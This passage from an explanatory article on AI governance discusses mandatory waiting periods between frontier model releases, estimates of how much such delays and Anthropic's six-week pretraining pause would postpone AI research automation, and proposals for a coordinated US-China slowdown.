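| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, so the first row may be closest to the present. As the loop gets shorter, the wait takes up a larger share of it, and the loop can never be shorter than the wait. In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum generation time, which is enough to rule out growth to infinity by a fixed date.

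The rule in Amodei's proposal applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making a series of small improvements that each fall below that threshold. To close this loophole, regulators would have to consider the improvements together.

The wait also gives people time to test the model. METR had ten working days with one of Anthropic's models before its release. A 14-day wait would just cover that, but would leave no time to act on the results. METR's broader assessment of Anthropic's progress took 78 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

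### What the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much delay these measures would cause (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The table shows the median delays, which have wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
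| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even then, it delays the full automation of AI research by about the length of one wait. A government that needed 18 months to pass and enforce a law would gain only two months.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so low because research continues during the delay, and the later training run can use whatever the researchers and their AI systems have discovered by then.

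*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (the model's parameters). Slowing capabilities was not the main purpose. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the security work succeeds, the delay could be worthwhile even though it hardly changes when dangerous abilities arrive. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

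These are voluntary steps by one company, Anthropic, which had already said that it might imminently meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. OpenAI has said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but that statement does not commit OpenAI to act at a particular point.

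### Slowing down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. This is the main argument for a coordinated slowdown, which is also the slowest response. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Because the countries don't trust each other, each would need a way to check that the others were complying. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

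Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down but rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If they are right, a wait of 14 or 90 days would be far too short, except as practice for a longer one.

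Whichever side is right, most of the work has to be done before the alarm. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their responses in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also suggest requiring developers to report the kinds of figures Anthropic has proposed publishing. If those reports were already routine, confirming an alarm might take weeks instead of the three months budgeted.
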